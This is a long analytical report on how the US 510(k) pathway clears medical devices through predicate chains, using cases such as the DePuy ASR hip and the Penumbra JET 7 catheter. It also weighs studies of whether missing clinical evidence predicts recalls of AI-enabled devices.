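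A serious recall could also lead to recalls of related devices because it gives the maker, the FDA and hospitals reason to look harder at similar products. They may find defects that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Recall rates do seem to depend on how closely devices are scrutinized. In Zhalechian's data, 12% of devices from American makers had a recall, compared with 2% of those from South Korean makers. Zhalechian and colleagues suspected that more frequent inspections and a greater risk of lawsuits in the United States explained some of the difference.

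Differences in scrutiny are unlikely to explain all of Kadakia's result. As with the gap between PMA and 510(k) devices, detection alone could produce it only if most dangerous defects in one group went unnoticed. If detection alone explained the ratio of 6.40, at most 16% of the dangerous defects among descendants of recall-free predicates could have been found, or 28% at the lower end of the confidence interval. Scrutiny could explain Everhart's result much more easily. Finding about 55% of defects in one group and nearly all of them in the other would be enough to produce it.

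Both devices in some of the pairs may also come from the same company. Makers often cite their own earlier models, and a fault in a shared part could lead to the recall of both models at once. The predicate system did not create that defect, since the company would probably have reused the part under any system of review.

Henry objected that makers fix the problems that lead to recalls, and the corrected device may be a good predicate. Zhalechian's results partly support this, because older recalls were linked to less added risk than recent ones. They also suggest that a device is a riskier predicate while its repair is new or unfinished. Henry also argued that any predicate counts as safe and effective because it has been cleared and is on the market, but clearance establishes only that a device is equivalent to an earlier one.

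The evidence is therefore stronger for using predicate recalls as a warning sign than for treating them as a cause of later recalls. Semenov reports in *Researchers Use AI to Better Predict Medical Device Recalls* that DeepPredicate, a model Everhart and others developed and tested on 45,398 devices, improved its score for predicting recalls by 6.56 percentage points by using the network of links between devices and their predicates. Reviewers can use this warning sign to decide which files to read most closely, whatever its cause. But a ban on recalled predicates may do little if the danger comes from the type of product, because a maker could cite a different predicate that had not been recalled and sell exactly the same device.

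Makers do not have to disclose that a predicate has an ongoing recall. Everhart's team proposed requiring them to do so and to explain why the new device is free of the same problem. This is milder than a ban, but it would at least address the copied flaw directly. In 2012, after surgical meshes injured thousands of women, Edward Markey, then a congressman, proposed a bill to reform the process, but it did not become law.

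### The 95 ancestors of a metal hip

Defects can also arise when a maker combines parts that each have an acceptable predicate. DePuy's ASR XL was a total hip replacement in which a metal ball turned inside a metal cup. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA records to trace the version that the agency cleared in July 2008 back through 95 devices over more than five decades. Fifty-two were cups for the hip socket, and 15 were balls or the sleeves that fit them. The other 28 included stems, which anchor the ball in the thigh bone.

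Metal-on-metal hips were Class III devices, but makers could use 510(k) for them until the FDA either moved the hips to a lower class or issued a rule requiring PMA. Congress told the agency in 1990 to set a timetable for doing this. In December 2012, 19 types of Class III device could still reach patients through 510(k), including metal-on-metal hips. The FDA later required trials for the hips. DePuy obtained clearance for the ASR XL without a clinical study.

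Makers can claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole ones. This is a serious weakness for artificial joints, because how well a joint works depends on how its parts move against each other. A hip implant's cup and ball may each have done well when paired with other parts, but surgeons can't tell from those records how much metal will wear off when the two are used together for years. The FDA's rule against split predicates offers little protection here, since it applies to devices with different intended uses and all of these parts are for replacing a hip.

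In September 2008, two months after clearance, Australia's national joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing the implant unusually often. DePuy recalled it there in 2009 and gave "declining demand" as a reason. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. By then about 93,000 patients had received an ASR hip of some kind, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. Complications included loosening of the implant, damage to the surrounding tissue and raised levels of cobalt and chromium. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Redberg warned that some patients would end up needing a walker or wheelchair.

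DePuy also made an ASR for hip resurfacing, in which the surgeon caps the ball of the joint instead of replacing it. The BMJ found that this version reached patients in Europe but never gained approval in the United States. Resurfacing was a new technique in the United States, so the implant had to go through PMA, and the FDA asked DePuy for a clinical study. The total hip replacement needed no such study because it had a long line of predicates. This difference in treatment was not based on evidence that one implant was safer than the other.

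The ancestry does not prove that the ASR XL inherited its fault from any of the 95 devices, since the problem may have been new to this combination of parts. Ardaugh and colleagues objected instead that the long chain of comparisons gave no assurance that the final implant was safe. Surgical meshes have a similar history. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two of them were on sale before 1976, so the FDA's website has no safety data on them. Six had no summary in the agency's database, and the other three had summaries that mentioned bench tests without giving results and contained no clinical data.

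### How small losses add up

A long chain of comparisons can also allow performance to decline gradually. Each new device has to match its predicate, but nobody has to compare it with the first device in the chain. Suppose reviewers accept a device that performs at least 98% as well as its predicate, and each new device only just meets that standard. After ten such steps, the latest device performs about 82% (0.98¹⁰) as well as the original, even though every device passed its own comparison.

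Ten steps is a realistic length for a chain. In Everhart's sample, a device's newest predicate was 3.6 years old on average, so a chain running from 2018 back to 1976 could have about 12 links. If each link lost 2% of performance, the last device would have 78% of the original performance.

A device's failure rate can rise substantially over several generations even when each increase is too small to detect easily. Suppose 3% of patients with a hip implant need it replaced within five years, and that rate rises by a tenth with each generation. A trial with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level would need about 53,000 patients in each group to detect the first increase, from 3.0% to 3.3%. After ten such increases the rate is 7.8%, and a few hundred patients in each group would be enough to show the difference from the original. Comparing each new device with a fixed standard as well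 as with its predicate would expose this drift. The same approach would expose drift in an AI model that its developer compares only with the previous version.

Makers also improve their products, so drift is not inevitable. If five of the ten steps made the device 2% worse and five made it 2% better, the last device would perform almost exactly as well as the first. Neither *JAMA* study measured performance from one generation to the next, so the 2% is only an illustration. Some indirect evidence suggests that accumulated changes matter. Among PMA devices, Dubin and colleagues found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 32% higher risk of a Class I recall, although a device with more versions also has more chances of a recall.

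Small changes did seem to matter for Penumbra's JET 7, a catheter doctors used to remove blood clots from the brains of stroke patients. Schneider (2021), in *Experts: Penumbra Recall Highlights 'Device Creep'*, summarised a review of the device's history by a team including Harlan Krumholz, who also worked on Kadakia's study. The line began in 2007, when the FDA cleared the first Penumbra system as equivalent to another company's clot remover, the Merci Retriever, which it had also cleared through 510(k). The main trial of the Penumbra system had 125 patients and no comparison group.

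Over the next decade the FDA cleared 12 more Penumbra devices on the strength of earlier ones. According to the agency's decision letters, only one of the 12 had new clinical data. Six had new animal data, and the rest relied on bench tests and checks that the materials were safe in the body. For the JET 7, Penumbra submitted a review of the literature and animal data that it already had.

Penumbra recalled the JET 7 in December 2020, just over a year after clearance. By then there were more than 200 reports of adverse events, including 14 deaths. Krumholz and colleagues called the problem "device creep" and argued that changes to the catheter's design had looked harmless in bench tests but raised safety concerns in patients. The reports don't establish that the catheter caused each death, since stroke patients are already in grave danger. They also don't show whether the problem built up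 over several generations or came from the last change alone. In either case, comparison with the predicate had not revealed the problem, and activist investors were the ones who drew public attention to the injuries and deaths.

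## What evidence stood behind AI-enabled devices when they were cleared?

Most AI-enabled devices reach American hospitals through 510(k), the same route as catheters and hip implants. The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, last updated on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the list that month, including 1,230 in radiology (76%), 154 in cardiology and 76 in neurology. 510(k) accounted for 1,553 of the devices (96%), De Novo for 40 and PMA for 21. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports the same 510(k) share from a separate study of the list up to the end of 2025. The number of listed devices authorised each year rose from 6 in 2015 to 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025.

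The count is approximate because the FDA finds these devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and classifications. On the page that hosts the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA warns that it is not comprehensive. The list also mixes very different products. Of the 903 devices listed by the end of August 2024, 664 were software alone and 239 were hardware with software in it, such as scanners (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*). According to Mesko, none of the devices authorised by September 2026 used generative AI or a large language model. The FDA had published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI in devices the month before.

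### What each kind of test can show

The cheapest way to test a diagnostic tool clinically is to run it on stored scans for which the correct diagnosis is already known. The test usually measures sensitivity, the share of sick patients the tool flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Makers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A high AUC does not guarantee good results, because the maker still has to choose the score at which the tool raises an alert. Windecker and colleagues found a few devices with a high AUC but very low sensitivity or specificity.

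In a reader study, doctors interpret the same cases with and without the software. This is closer to real use than testing the software alone, because a doctor can dismiss a correct alert or accept a wrong one. But the doctors know they are in a study, no patient is waiting for the answer, and disease is usually much more common among the test cases than in a clinic.

Prospective studies use the tool on new patients as they arrive, and can expose problems that don't show up in a tidy set of stored scans, such as blurred images, missing records, and alerts that nobody has time to answer. To find out whether patients are better off, researchers have to compare deaths, strokes, readmissions or similar outcomes in patients treated with and without the tool. Assigning patients at random makes the two groups alike in other respects. But a randomised study can still measure something other than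 patient outcomes. The randomised MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two radiologists, and its 2023 report describes it as a study of screening accuracy.

Suppose a company makes software that flags bleeding in the brain on emergency scans, so that radiologists read those scans first. The company tests it on 300 stored scans, half of which show bleeding. The software catches 141 of the 150 bleeds, a sensitivity of 94%, and wrongly flags 15 of the other 150 scans, a specificity of 90%, so about nine out of ten alerts in the test are correct.

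A hospital then runs the software on 10,000 scans, of which 100 show bleeding. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software flags 94 of those scans and 990 without bleeding, so fewer than one alert in ten is correct. Radiologists may start to ignore the alerts, and patients with other emergencies may wait behind the false alarms. Even if radiologists respond to every alert immediately, patients benefit only if an earlier reading leads to earlier treatment, and it may not in a hospital that already reads emergency scans within minutes. Software that passes its test on stored scans could therefore still fail a trial that measured death and disability.

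A tool's accuracy can also fall when it moves to new hospitals. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The paper does not describe the model as FDA-cleared, so the case is a warning about wide use without independent testing, but it is not evidence about FDA review.

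### What makers reported

Windecker and colleagues read the public summary of each of the 903 devices on the FDA's website. Makers reported a clinical performance study, meaning a test on patient data, for 505 devices (55.9%). For 218 (24.1%), they stated that they had done none. The summaries for the remaining 180 (19.9%) did not include whether a study had been done.

Of the 505 reported studies, 12 (2.4%) were randomised, 41 (8.1%) were prospective but not randomised, and 193 (38.2%) were retrospective, meaning they used existing data. Makers did not specify the design of the other 259, just over half. Windecker and colleagues conclude that most of the studies were retrospective, which is true only of those with a known design. Makers also often left out basic results, giving a sensitivity for 183 of the 505 devices and an AUC for 82.

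Only 145 of the studies (28.7%) gave sex-specific data, and 117 (23.2%) gave data by age. These breakdowns matter because a model trained mostly on one group of patients may do worse on another. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 11 studies of AI in cardiology, nine of which found significant performance differences between racial or ethnic groups. In some, sensitivity differed between Black and White patients by as much as 13 percentage points.

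Many of the studies were probably too small to detect such differences. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Makers gave a sample size for fewer than half of them, with a median of 300 and a range of 5 to 374,160. A study of 300 patients may include only 15 sick patients from a particular age group. If the tool correctly flags 14 of the 15, its true sensitivity in that group could be anywhere from 68% to nearly 100%.

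Reporting on who was in the studies has improved. Almarie and colleagues found that makers gave patients' race or ethnicity for 15.5% of the 168 devices they studied, all authorised in 2024. Earlier research they cite found 3.6% for devices authorised up to 2023. But reporting of safety assessments has become less common. Lin and colleagues found safety assessment results in 36.8% of summaries for devices cleared before 2021, but in only 13.4% of later ones.

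In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched more recent summaries for evidence on six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare. They began with 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and set aside 586 that contained no relevant evidence. None of the remaining 519 had evidence on all six principles, and 128 (24.7%) had no evidence on any of them.

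The 24.7% understates how many summaries lack evidence, because the researchers had already excluded more than half of them for that reason. With those included, 714 of 1,105 summaries (65%) have no evidence on any principle. The last column below shows the figure for each principle with the same correction.

| Principle | Examples of what counted as evidence | Summaries with evidence | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
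|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Tests with noisy or varied data | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Tests at several institutions or on outside data | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Feedback from clinicians, usability tests | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results for subgroups of patients | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Records of data and model versions, logging | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
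| Explainability | Highlighting the part of an image behind a result | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

These principles are broader than the legal standard for clearance, and some matter less for certain products. Explainability, for example, matters little for a tool that sharpens images. The fairness and universality figures are more worrying, because nearly any tool that interprets scans will be used on scans from patients and machines unlike those in its training data. Among the 519 summaries, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Salih and colleagues found no significant change over the five years in how many summaries covered at least three principles.

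### The search for patient outcomes

Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to find out how many AI-enabled devices anyone had tested for their effect on patients' health. They took all 1,357 devices authorised up to 5 December 2025 and searched in three stages:

- An automated search of PubMed, a database of medical research, combined the names of devices and makers with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission".
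- A program collected the registration numbers of clinical trials from the devices' 510(k) summary pages.
- The researchers then looked for publications linked to those trial numbers.

The researchers found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%). Of these devices, 12 had results posted in the trial registry and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. The researchers also looked at each trial's main endpoint, the result it was chiefly designed to measure. In 28 trials, this was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure, such as a physiological reading. In three, it was a process measure, such as how efficiently staff worked. In the other three, which covered 0.2% of all devices, it was an outcome patients would notice themselves, such as survival, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to function.

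The paper's title says that only three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes", which is more than this search can establish. The trial numbers came from summaries that makers wrote for clearance, so a trial that began later could easily be missing. The researchers could not open every summary in full and did not look systematically for unregistered studies. An automated search by product name can also miss papers written before a tool had its brand name.

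Lin and colleagues searched for each device by name, maker and institution, and found related peer-reviewed research for 272 of 691 devices (39.4%). Abulibdeh's figure was much lower, at 12 of 1,357, probably mostly because it includes only publications tied to a registered trial. Many of the 272 devices may have had only a paper on accuracy.

But Lin and colleagues also found that makers reported patient outcomes in the summaries for only three of the 691 devices, even though this count included vital signs, which Abulibdeh's team would probably have excluded. These may not be the same three devices that Abulibdeh's team found. Even if Abulibdeh's search missed nine out of every ten relevant trials, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of the list. Such trials are therefore rare, although the exact figure is doubtful.

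### Predicates without AI

The maker of an AI-enabled device can compare it with a predicate that contains no AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) mapped the predicates of AI-enabled devices cleared from 2019 to 2021, and the predicates of those predicates. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. In some radiology and haematology chains, no predicate after 2001 had an AI component.

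Almarie and colleagues identified 141 different main predicates for the AI-enabled devices cleared in 2024, and 50 of them (35%) had no AI. Some of those 50 may contain AI, because the researchers classified them using the FDA's list, which is incomplete. Only four of the 141 predicates had come through De Novo, and the other 137 through 510(k).

A predicate without AI is sometimes a sensible choice. Suppose radiologists use an older program to trace the outline of a tumour by hand, and a new program uses AI to draw the outline for them to check. Both have the same intended use, and the maker can show whether the AI's outlines match those traced by hand. But the AI may fail in ways that hand tracing does not, for example on images from a scanner that wasn't in its training data. Years of trouble-free use of the older program would not reveal such failures.

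The AI's task can also change from one device to the next. Muehlematter and colleagues found that this was common in radiology and considered it a safety concern, although only a few recalls by then might have involved the AI itself. *Left to Their Own Devices*, a 2010 critique of FDA device review, describes an early example. In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS, a computerised test for illegal drugs. It became the predicate for software cleared in 2005 that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders by comparing blood results with a database. That software was the predicate for the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, cleared in 2008, which compares gene activity in a tumour with the patterns of 15 common cancers to find out where the disease began.

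All three products match a sample against stored data, but detecting drugs successfully is no evidence that the same approach can identify cancers. Pathwork may have submitted good data on its own test. If so, those data supported the product, and the comparison with earlier products added almost nothing.

### What the public record leaves out

The researchers who counted missing studies worked from public summaries, while FDA reviewers see the whole submission. The FDA states that the summaries "do not include most of the information that may be submitted", and that it considers whether a device's studies suit the intended use. Salih and colleagues caution that a gap in a summary does not prove the maker failed to do the work.

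The full submissions may contain some of the evidence missing from the summaries. If all 180 devices with unclear summaries in Windecker and colleagues' data had a clinical performance study, the share with a study would rise from 56% to 76%. But the makers of another 218 devices stated that they had done none. Hospitals cannot see the full submissions, so any evidence found only there does not help them choose between two tools.

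For some of those 218, a clinical study may have been unnecessary. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* lists image-processing software as the largest group among the 211 devices that the FDA added to its list in July 2025, with 58 entries. If a tool measures an organ, its maker can compare the results with experts' measurements or test the tool on a physical model of known size. Lin and colleagues report that CorticoMetrics, for example, compared the output of its brain-imaging software THINQ with expert-labelled images and used repeat scans to check consistency. A trial that measured deaths would need a huge number of patients to detect any benefit from slightly better measurements, and few people would learn much from it.

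Makers may also describe such checks as laboratory tests and state that they did no clinical study, even when the images came from patients. Most devices in the 510(k) pathway need no clinical data, so the 56% of AI-enabled devices with a reported clinical study may be a fairly high share. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare AI-enabled devices with other devices, so their study cannot show whether the evidence for AI-enabled devices is weaker.

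The low-risk defence is much less convincing for software that checks for cancer or sets the order in which doctors see emergency patients. Nobody has counted how many of the devices without studies are of this kind. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not record each device's risk class or how independently it works, so their 0.2% covers both measuring tools and software that can change a diagnosis. The FDA's risk classes would not have separated the two well, since all 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues studied were in Class II.

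No outsider is required to read the unpublished tests of a self-certified AI system, so its developer cannot argue that a regulator has seen more evidence than the public has.

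## Does missing evidence predict recalls of AI-enabled devices?

Makers have recalled AI-enabled devices with no reported clinical study about three times as often as those with one. Two research teams found a similar gap, in largely the same set of devices. It is much less clear how much of the gap the missing studies explain. Scanners and other machines have far more recalls than software alone, and their makers may also be less likely to report a clinical study.

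### Sixty devices and 182 recall events

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked the 950 devices then on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database in November 2024. It sorted the devices by whether their public summaries reported no clinical validation, a test on existing data, or a prospective trial. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%).

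Those 60 devices accounted for 182 recall events, because the researchers counted every pairing of a recall number with a device as one event. A few devices can make up much of such a count. Lin and colleagues found recalls for 40 of their 691 AI-enabled devices. Of those 40, 25 had a single recall, while one device with errors in radiation doses and treatment plans had 27, almost a quarter of all the recalls in their study.

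Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, but this is a share of events, not of devices. Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of devices still had no recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five, using a method that allows for some devices having been on sale longer than others. The 43.4% is also partly due to many devices having been on sale for less than two years, so any recalls they had were necessarily early.

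AI-enabled devices seem to be recalled sooner than usual. Their recall rates were 3.4% within one year and 8.2% within five, compared with 1.6% and 7.4% in Maisel's data on all 510(k) devices, so the risk was about twice as high in the first year but similar over five years. The comparison is rough because the two groups are more than a decade apart.

Lee and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a device changes its odds of a recall (the number of recalled devices divided by the number not recalled). Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from other companies (2.4 to 14.6). The regression adjusted for both features, medical specialty, and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020.

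Tinglong Dai, the study's senior author, told MedTech Dive that makers skip clinical studies because the law does not require them, and called this "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The regression shows an association, which does not establish a cause.

Lee and colleagues reported that 40% of recalled devices from private companies lacked validation, compared with 77.7% of those from established public companies and 96.9% of those from smaller public ones. These must be shares of recall events, not devices, because no whole number of devices out of 60 or fewer comes to 77.7%. A few devices with many recalls could therefore account for much of the difference. A better estimate comes from the study's averages of 3.4 recalls per recalled device without reported validation and about 1.9 per device with it, which imply that about 45 of the 60 recalled devices lacked it.

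### A threefold gap that shrinks in a model

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had sorted by clinical evidence. By the end of August 2024, makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of these within 458 days of authorisation.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Rate |
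|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Maker stated there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated either way | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Combining the last two rows gives a recall rate of 7.5% and an odds ratio of 3.1, close to the 2.8 in the earlier study. Both teams worked from the same FDA list, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent data. Lee and colleagues had only 47 more devices and three more months of recalls, yet found 17 more recalled devices, so the two teams probably matched recalls to devices in different ways.

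Ren and colleagues then modelled the time from authorisation to recall. In their model, the chance that a device has had a recall by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^α × e^η)

Here λ and α describe when devices in general are recalled, and η adds up the effects of a particular device's features. A hazard ratio measures each effect, with 1 meaning no effect.

The model had more than 30 features, but the data included only 43 recalled devices. In an ordinary regression with so little data, some features would seem important by chance. Ren and colleagues used Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a prior, a starting assumption about how large the effects are likely to be. They chose a prior called a regularised horseshoe and assumed that about five of the features mattered and the rest had little or no effect. This prior gives each effect a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.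 A scale shared by all the features keeps these distributions narrow, which pulls weak effects towards zero, but each feature also has its own scale, which can widen its distribution if the data strongly support an effect. A further limit keeps strong effects from becoming implausibly large.

Physical hardware had the largest effect. Devices that combined hardware with software had a hazard ratio of 4.45 compared with software alone (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66). For devices whose makers had not stated whether there was a clinical study, the ratio was 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52). That interval is consistent with no effect, but also with a threefold increase in risk. Ren and colleagues list missing information about a study among the features associated with recall, but not a maker's statement that there was no study.

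They also calculated risks for a typical device in their data, a North American radiology product that combines hardware and software and has no safety reports. Its estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.69% with a clinical study, 4.91% without one and 5.40% if the information was missing. The estimated risk without a study was thus 1.3 times the risk with one, compared with a threefold difference in the raw figures. These estimates are very uncertain, and the interval for the 4.91% runs from 1.63% to 16.81%.

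Ren and colleagues counted a feature as associated with recall if its hazard ratio was at least 80% likely to be above 1 or at least 80% likely to be below 1. This rule is lenient because it allows up to a 20% chance that the effect goes the other way. For a 95% interval to exclude 1, that probability must be at least 97.5% in one direction. Without the horseshoe prior, about 40% of irrelevant features would pass the 80% rule in one direction or the other.

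The prior lowers that share, but some odd results still passed the rule. Compared with other devices, those with reported temperature problems had a hazard ratio of 0.45, and those with labelling problems had a ratio of 0.55. The first result rests on one recalled device and the second on two, and it is hard to see why temperature problems would protect a device from recall. The result for missing study information passed the same rule, so it is only suggestive.

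The true effect of missing evidence could still be larger than 1.3. The horseshoe prior pulls weak effects towards zero whether or not they are real. The model also adjusts for safety reports about each device, which may hide part of the effect. For example, poor testing might let a faulty device onto the market, where the fault leads to reports and the reports lead to a recall. Comparing only devices with similar reports would miss this effect of poor testing.

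The model may also overstate how well safety reports predict recalls. Devices named only in European field safety notices had a hazard ratio of 4.28, and Ren and colleagues suggest that combining such sources could help detect danger earlier. But a field safety notice announces that a maker is correcting a product, so it is often the European counterpart of a recall. The model also records only whether a notice had appeared by August 2024, so some notices may have come after the recalls they are supposed to predict.

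### Scanners and software

Makers had recalled 29 of the 239 devices that combined hardware and software (12.1%), compared with 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1%). Hardware can fail in many ways unrelated to AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a faulty lock that prevented scanning, lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head, and a scanner loud enough to damage patients' hearing. Testing an algorithm on patient data would not have prevented any of these problems. Makers can also test a scanner on physical models instead of patients, and may then report no clinical study. If so, devices without studies would have more recalls even if the studies made no difference.

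Suppose that clinical studies have no effect on recalls, so every hardware device has a 12.1% chance of recall and every software device a 2.1% chance. The table shows how many hardware devices each group would need to produce the recall rates that Ren and colleagues found.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Hardware devices needed | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 23 | 5% |
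| Maker stated there was none | 218 | 124 | 57% |
| Not stated either way | 180 | 92 | 51% |

Hardware could explain the whole gap only if about nine in ten hardware devices had no reported study. A less extreme split would still explain much of it. If 70 of the hardware devices had a reported study and 100 had a maker's statement that there was none, hardware alone would produce recall rates of 3.5% and 6.7%, almost a twofold gap. The data on individual devices are public, so other researchers could count the actual split. Comparing only software devices would be a cleaner test, but with 14 recalled devices it could detect only a very large effect.

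Lee and colleagues adjusted for specialty but not for hardware. The specialty adjustment is a poor substitute, because radiology includes both the scanners and the software that reads the scans.

The same omission affects their result for publicly traded companies. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) found that 399 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list were imaging systems such as ultrasound, CT and MRI scanners. Seven large manufacturers, including GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers and Philips, held 288 of these. Imaging systems made up 76% of the seven companies' entries but only 9% of everyone else's. Most of the seven are publicly traded, so the odds ratio of 5.9 may partly reflect the large share of imaging systems among their devices.

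In the study by Lee and colleagues, public companies accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too quickly, and they call for more research. But large companies also tend to have more units in use, and so more customers who might notice a fault. To test the investor explanation, researchers would have to compare similar products from public and private companies.

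### Untested or just undisclosed?

Both recall studies relied on public summaries, which may leave out tests that manufacturers ran. The preprint *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that critics often mistake poor disclosure for poor testing. AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* quotes two researchers who make the same argument. They suspect that nearly all AI tools of the type known as CADq have used clinical data for validation "even if this testing is not reported in the associated Summary". In their experience, the FDA expects data from several clinical sites that were not used to train the model.

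The preprint draws on its authors' experience developing several FDA-cleared AI devices. They know what reviewers ask for in practice, but they also benefit if clearance looks rigorous. If they are right, the recall studies show only that makers who disclose less have more recalls.

In the data from Ren and colleagues, devices whose makers did not mention a study were recalled at almost the same rate as devices whose makers stated that there was no study (7.2% and 7.8%). If most of the makers that did not mention a study had done a good one, and good studies prevent recalls, the first group should have had a lower rate. This suggests that either few of them had done a good study or the studies did little to prevent recalls. But the groups had only 13 and 17 recalled devices, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

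Lotter, one of the two researchers, also noted that makers tend to disclose less when they modify a device and submit a new 510(k). A sparse summary may therefore belong to the latest version of an established product. This could be another reason why devices with little reported evidence differ from the rest in ways unrelated to testing.

A newer prediction model is poor evidence about whether clinical testing matters. *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) describes a program trained to distinguish recalled devices from others. Its most influential feature was the number of patients in a device's clinical trials, and its AUC was 0.96, where 1 is perfect, on 261 devices held back from training. But the data on recalled and non-recalled devices came in different formats, and the researchers used a language model to fill in missing values, mostly for the recalled devices. The program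 may therefore have learned to recognise how the researchers had assembled the data.

### What went wrong with the recalled devices

A missing clinical test could explain a recall only if the test might have revealed the fault. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compares the recorded causes of 162 recalls of AI-enabled 510(k) devices with those of 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices.

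| Recorded cause | AI-enabled devices | Other 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|
| Software, including changes to it | 75 (46%) | 9% |
| Still under investigation by the maker | 37 (23%) | 9% |
| Design or control of the manufacturing process | 22 (14%) | 13% |
| Device design | 13 (8%) | 14% |
| All other causes | 15 (9%) | 54% |

Software caused 60% of the recalls of AI-enabled devices, excluding those still under investigation. Lin and colleagues, using their own categories, put the share at 75%. The causes come mainly from the manufacturers' own investigations, and the FDA checks that the reasoning makes sense.

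A software fault is not necessarily a fault in the AI. Of the 75 software recalls, 68 were for "software design", a category that could cover both a model that misreads scans and an ordinary programming error. Most of the individual recalls that Lin and colleagues describe were for ordinary errors, such as programs losing data, flipping images, showing another patient's scan or failing to start on time. Low sensitivity was the stated reason for only one of the 40 recalled devices. Two others gave false results because of faulty chemicals.

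Lee and colleagues classified 109 of their 182 events as "diagnostic or measurement errors". Besides any wrong diagnoses made by the AI itself, this category probably includes many faults like the flipped images, which can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. A clinical study might catch some of these faults, but so might ordinary software testing, which needs no patients.

For 12 of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, a safety database also recorded a problem with how people used the device. That does not show that these problems led to the recalls, so the data do not establish the paper's conclusion that usage problems "most often triggered recalls". Chen and colleagues found user error recorded as the cause of only two of the 162 recalls.

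### Why missed cases may never lead to a recall

Suppose a program that looks for lung cancer on chest scans finds 90% of cancers in its maker's tests. A hospital then buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different, and the program finds only 80%, missing 20 of every 100 patients with cancer instead of 10. The program keeps running and gives a plausible answer for every scan. The extra ten patients may not learn that they have cancer until many months later, perhaps at another hospital. If a doctor goes back to the original scan, it looks like an ordinary miss, because the program was already expected to miss one cancer in ten.

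To notice the change, the hospital would have to compare the program's answers with the final diagnoses of many patients. It would need about 85 patients with confirmed cancer to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from a known rate of 90%. If 1% of the people scanned have cancer, the hospital would have to follow up about 8,500 people, including all those the program marked as healthy.

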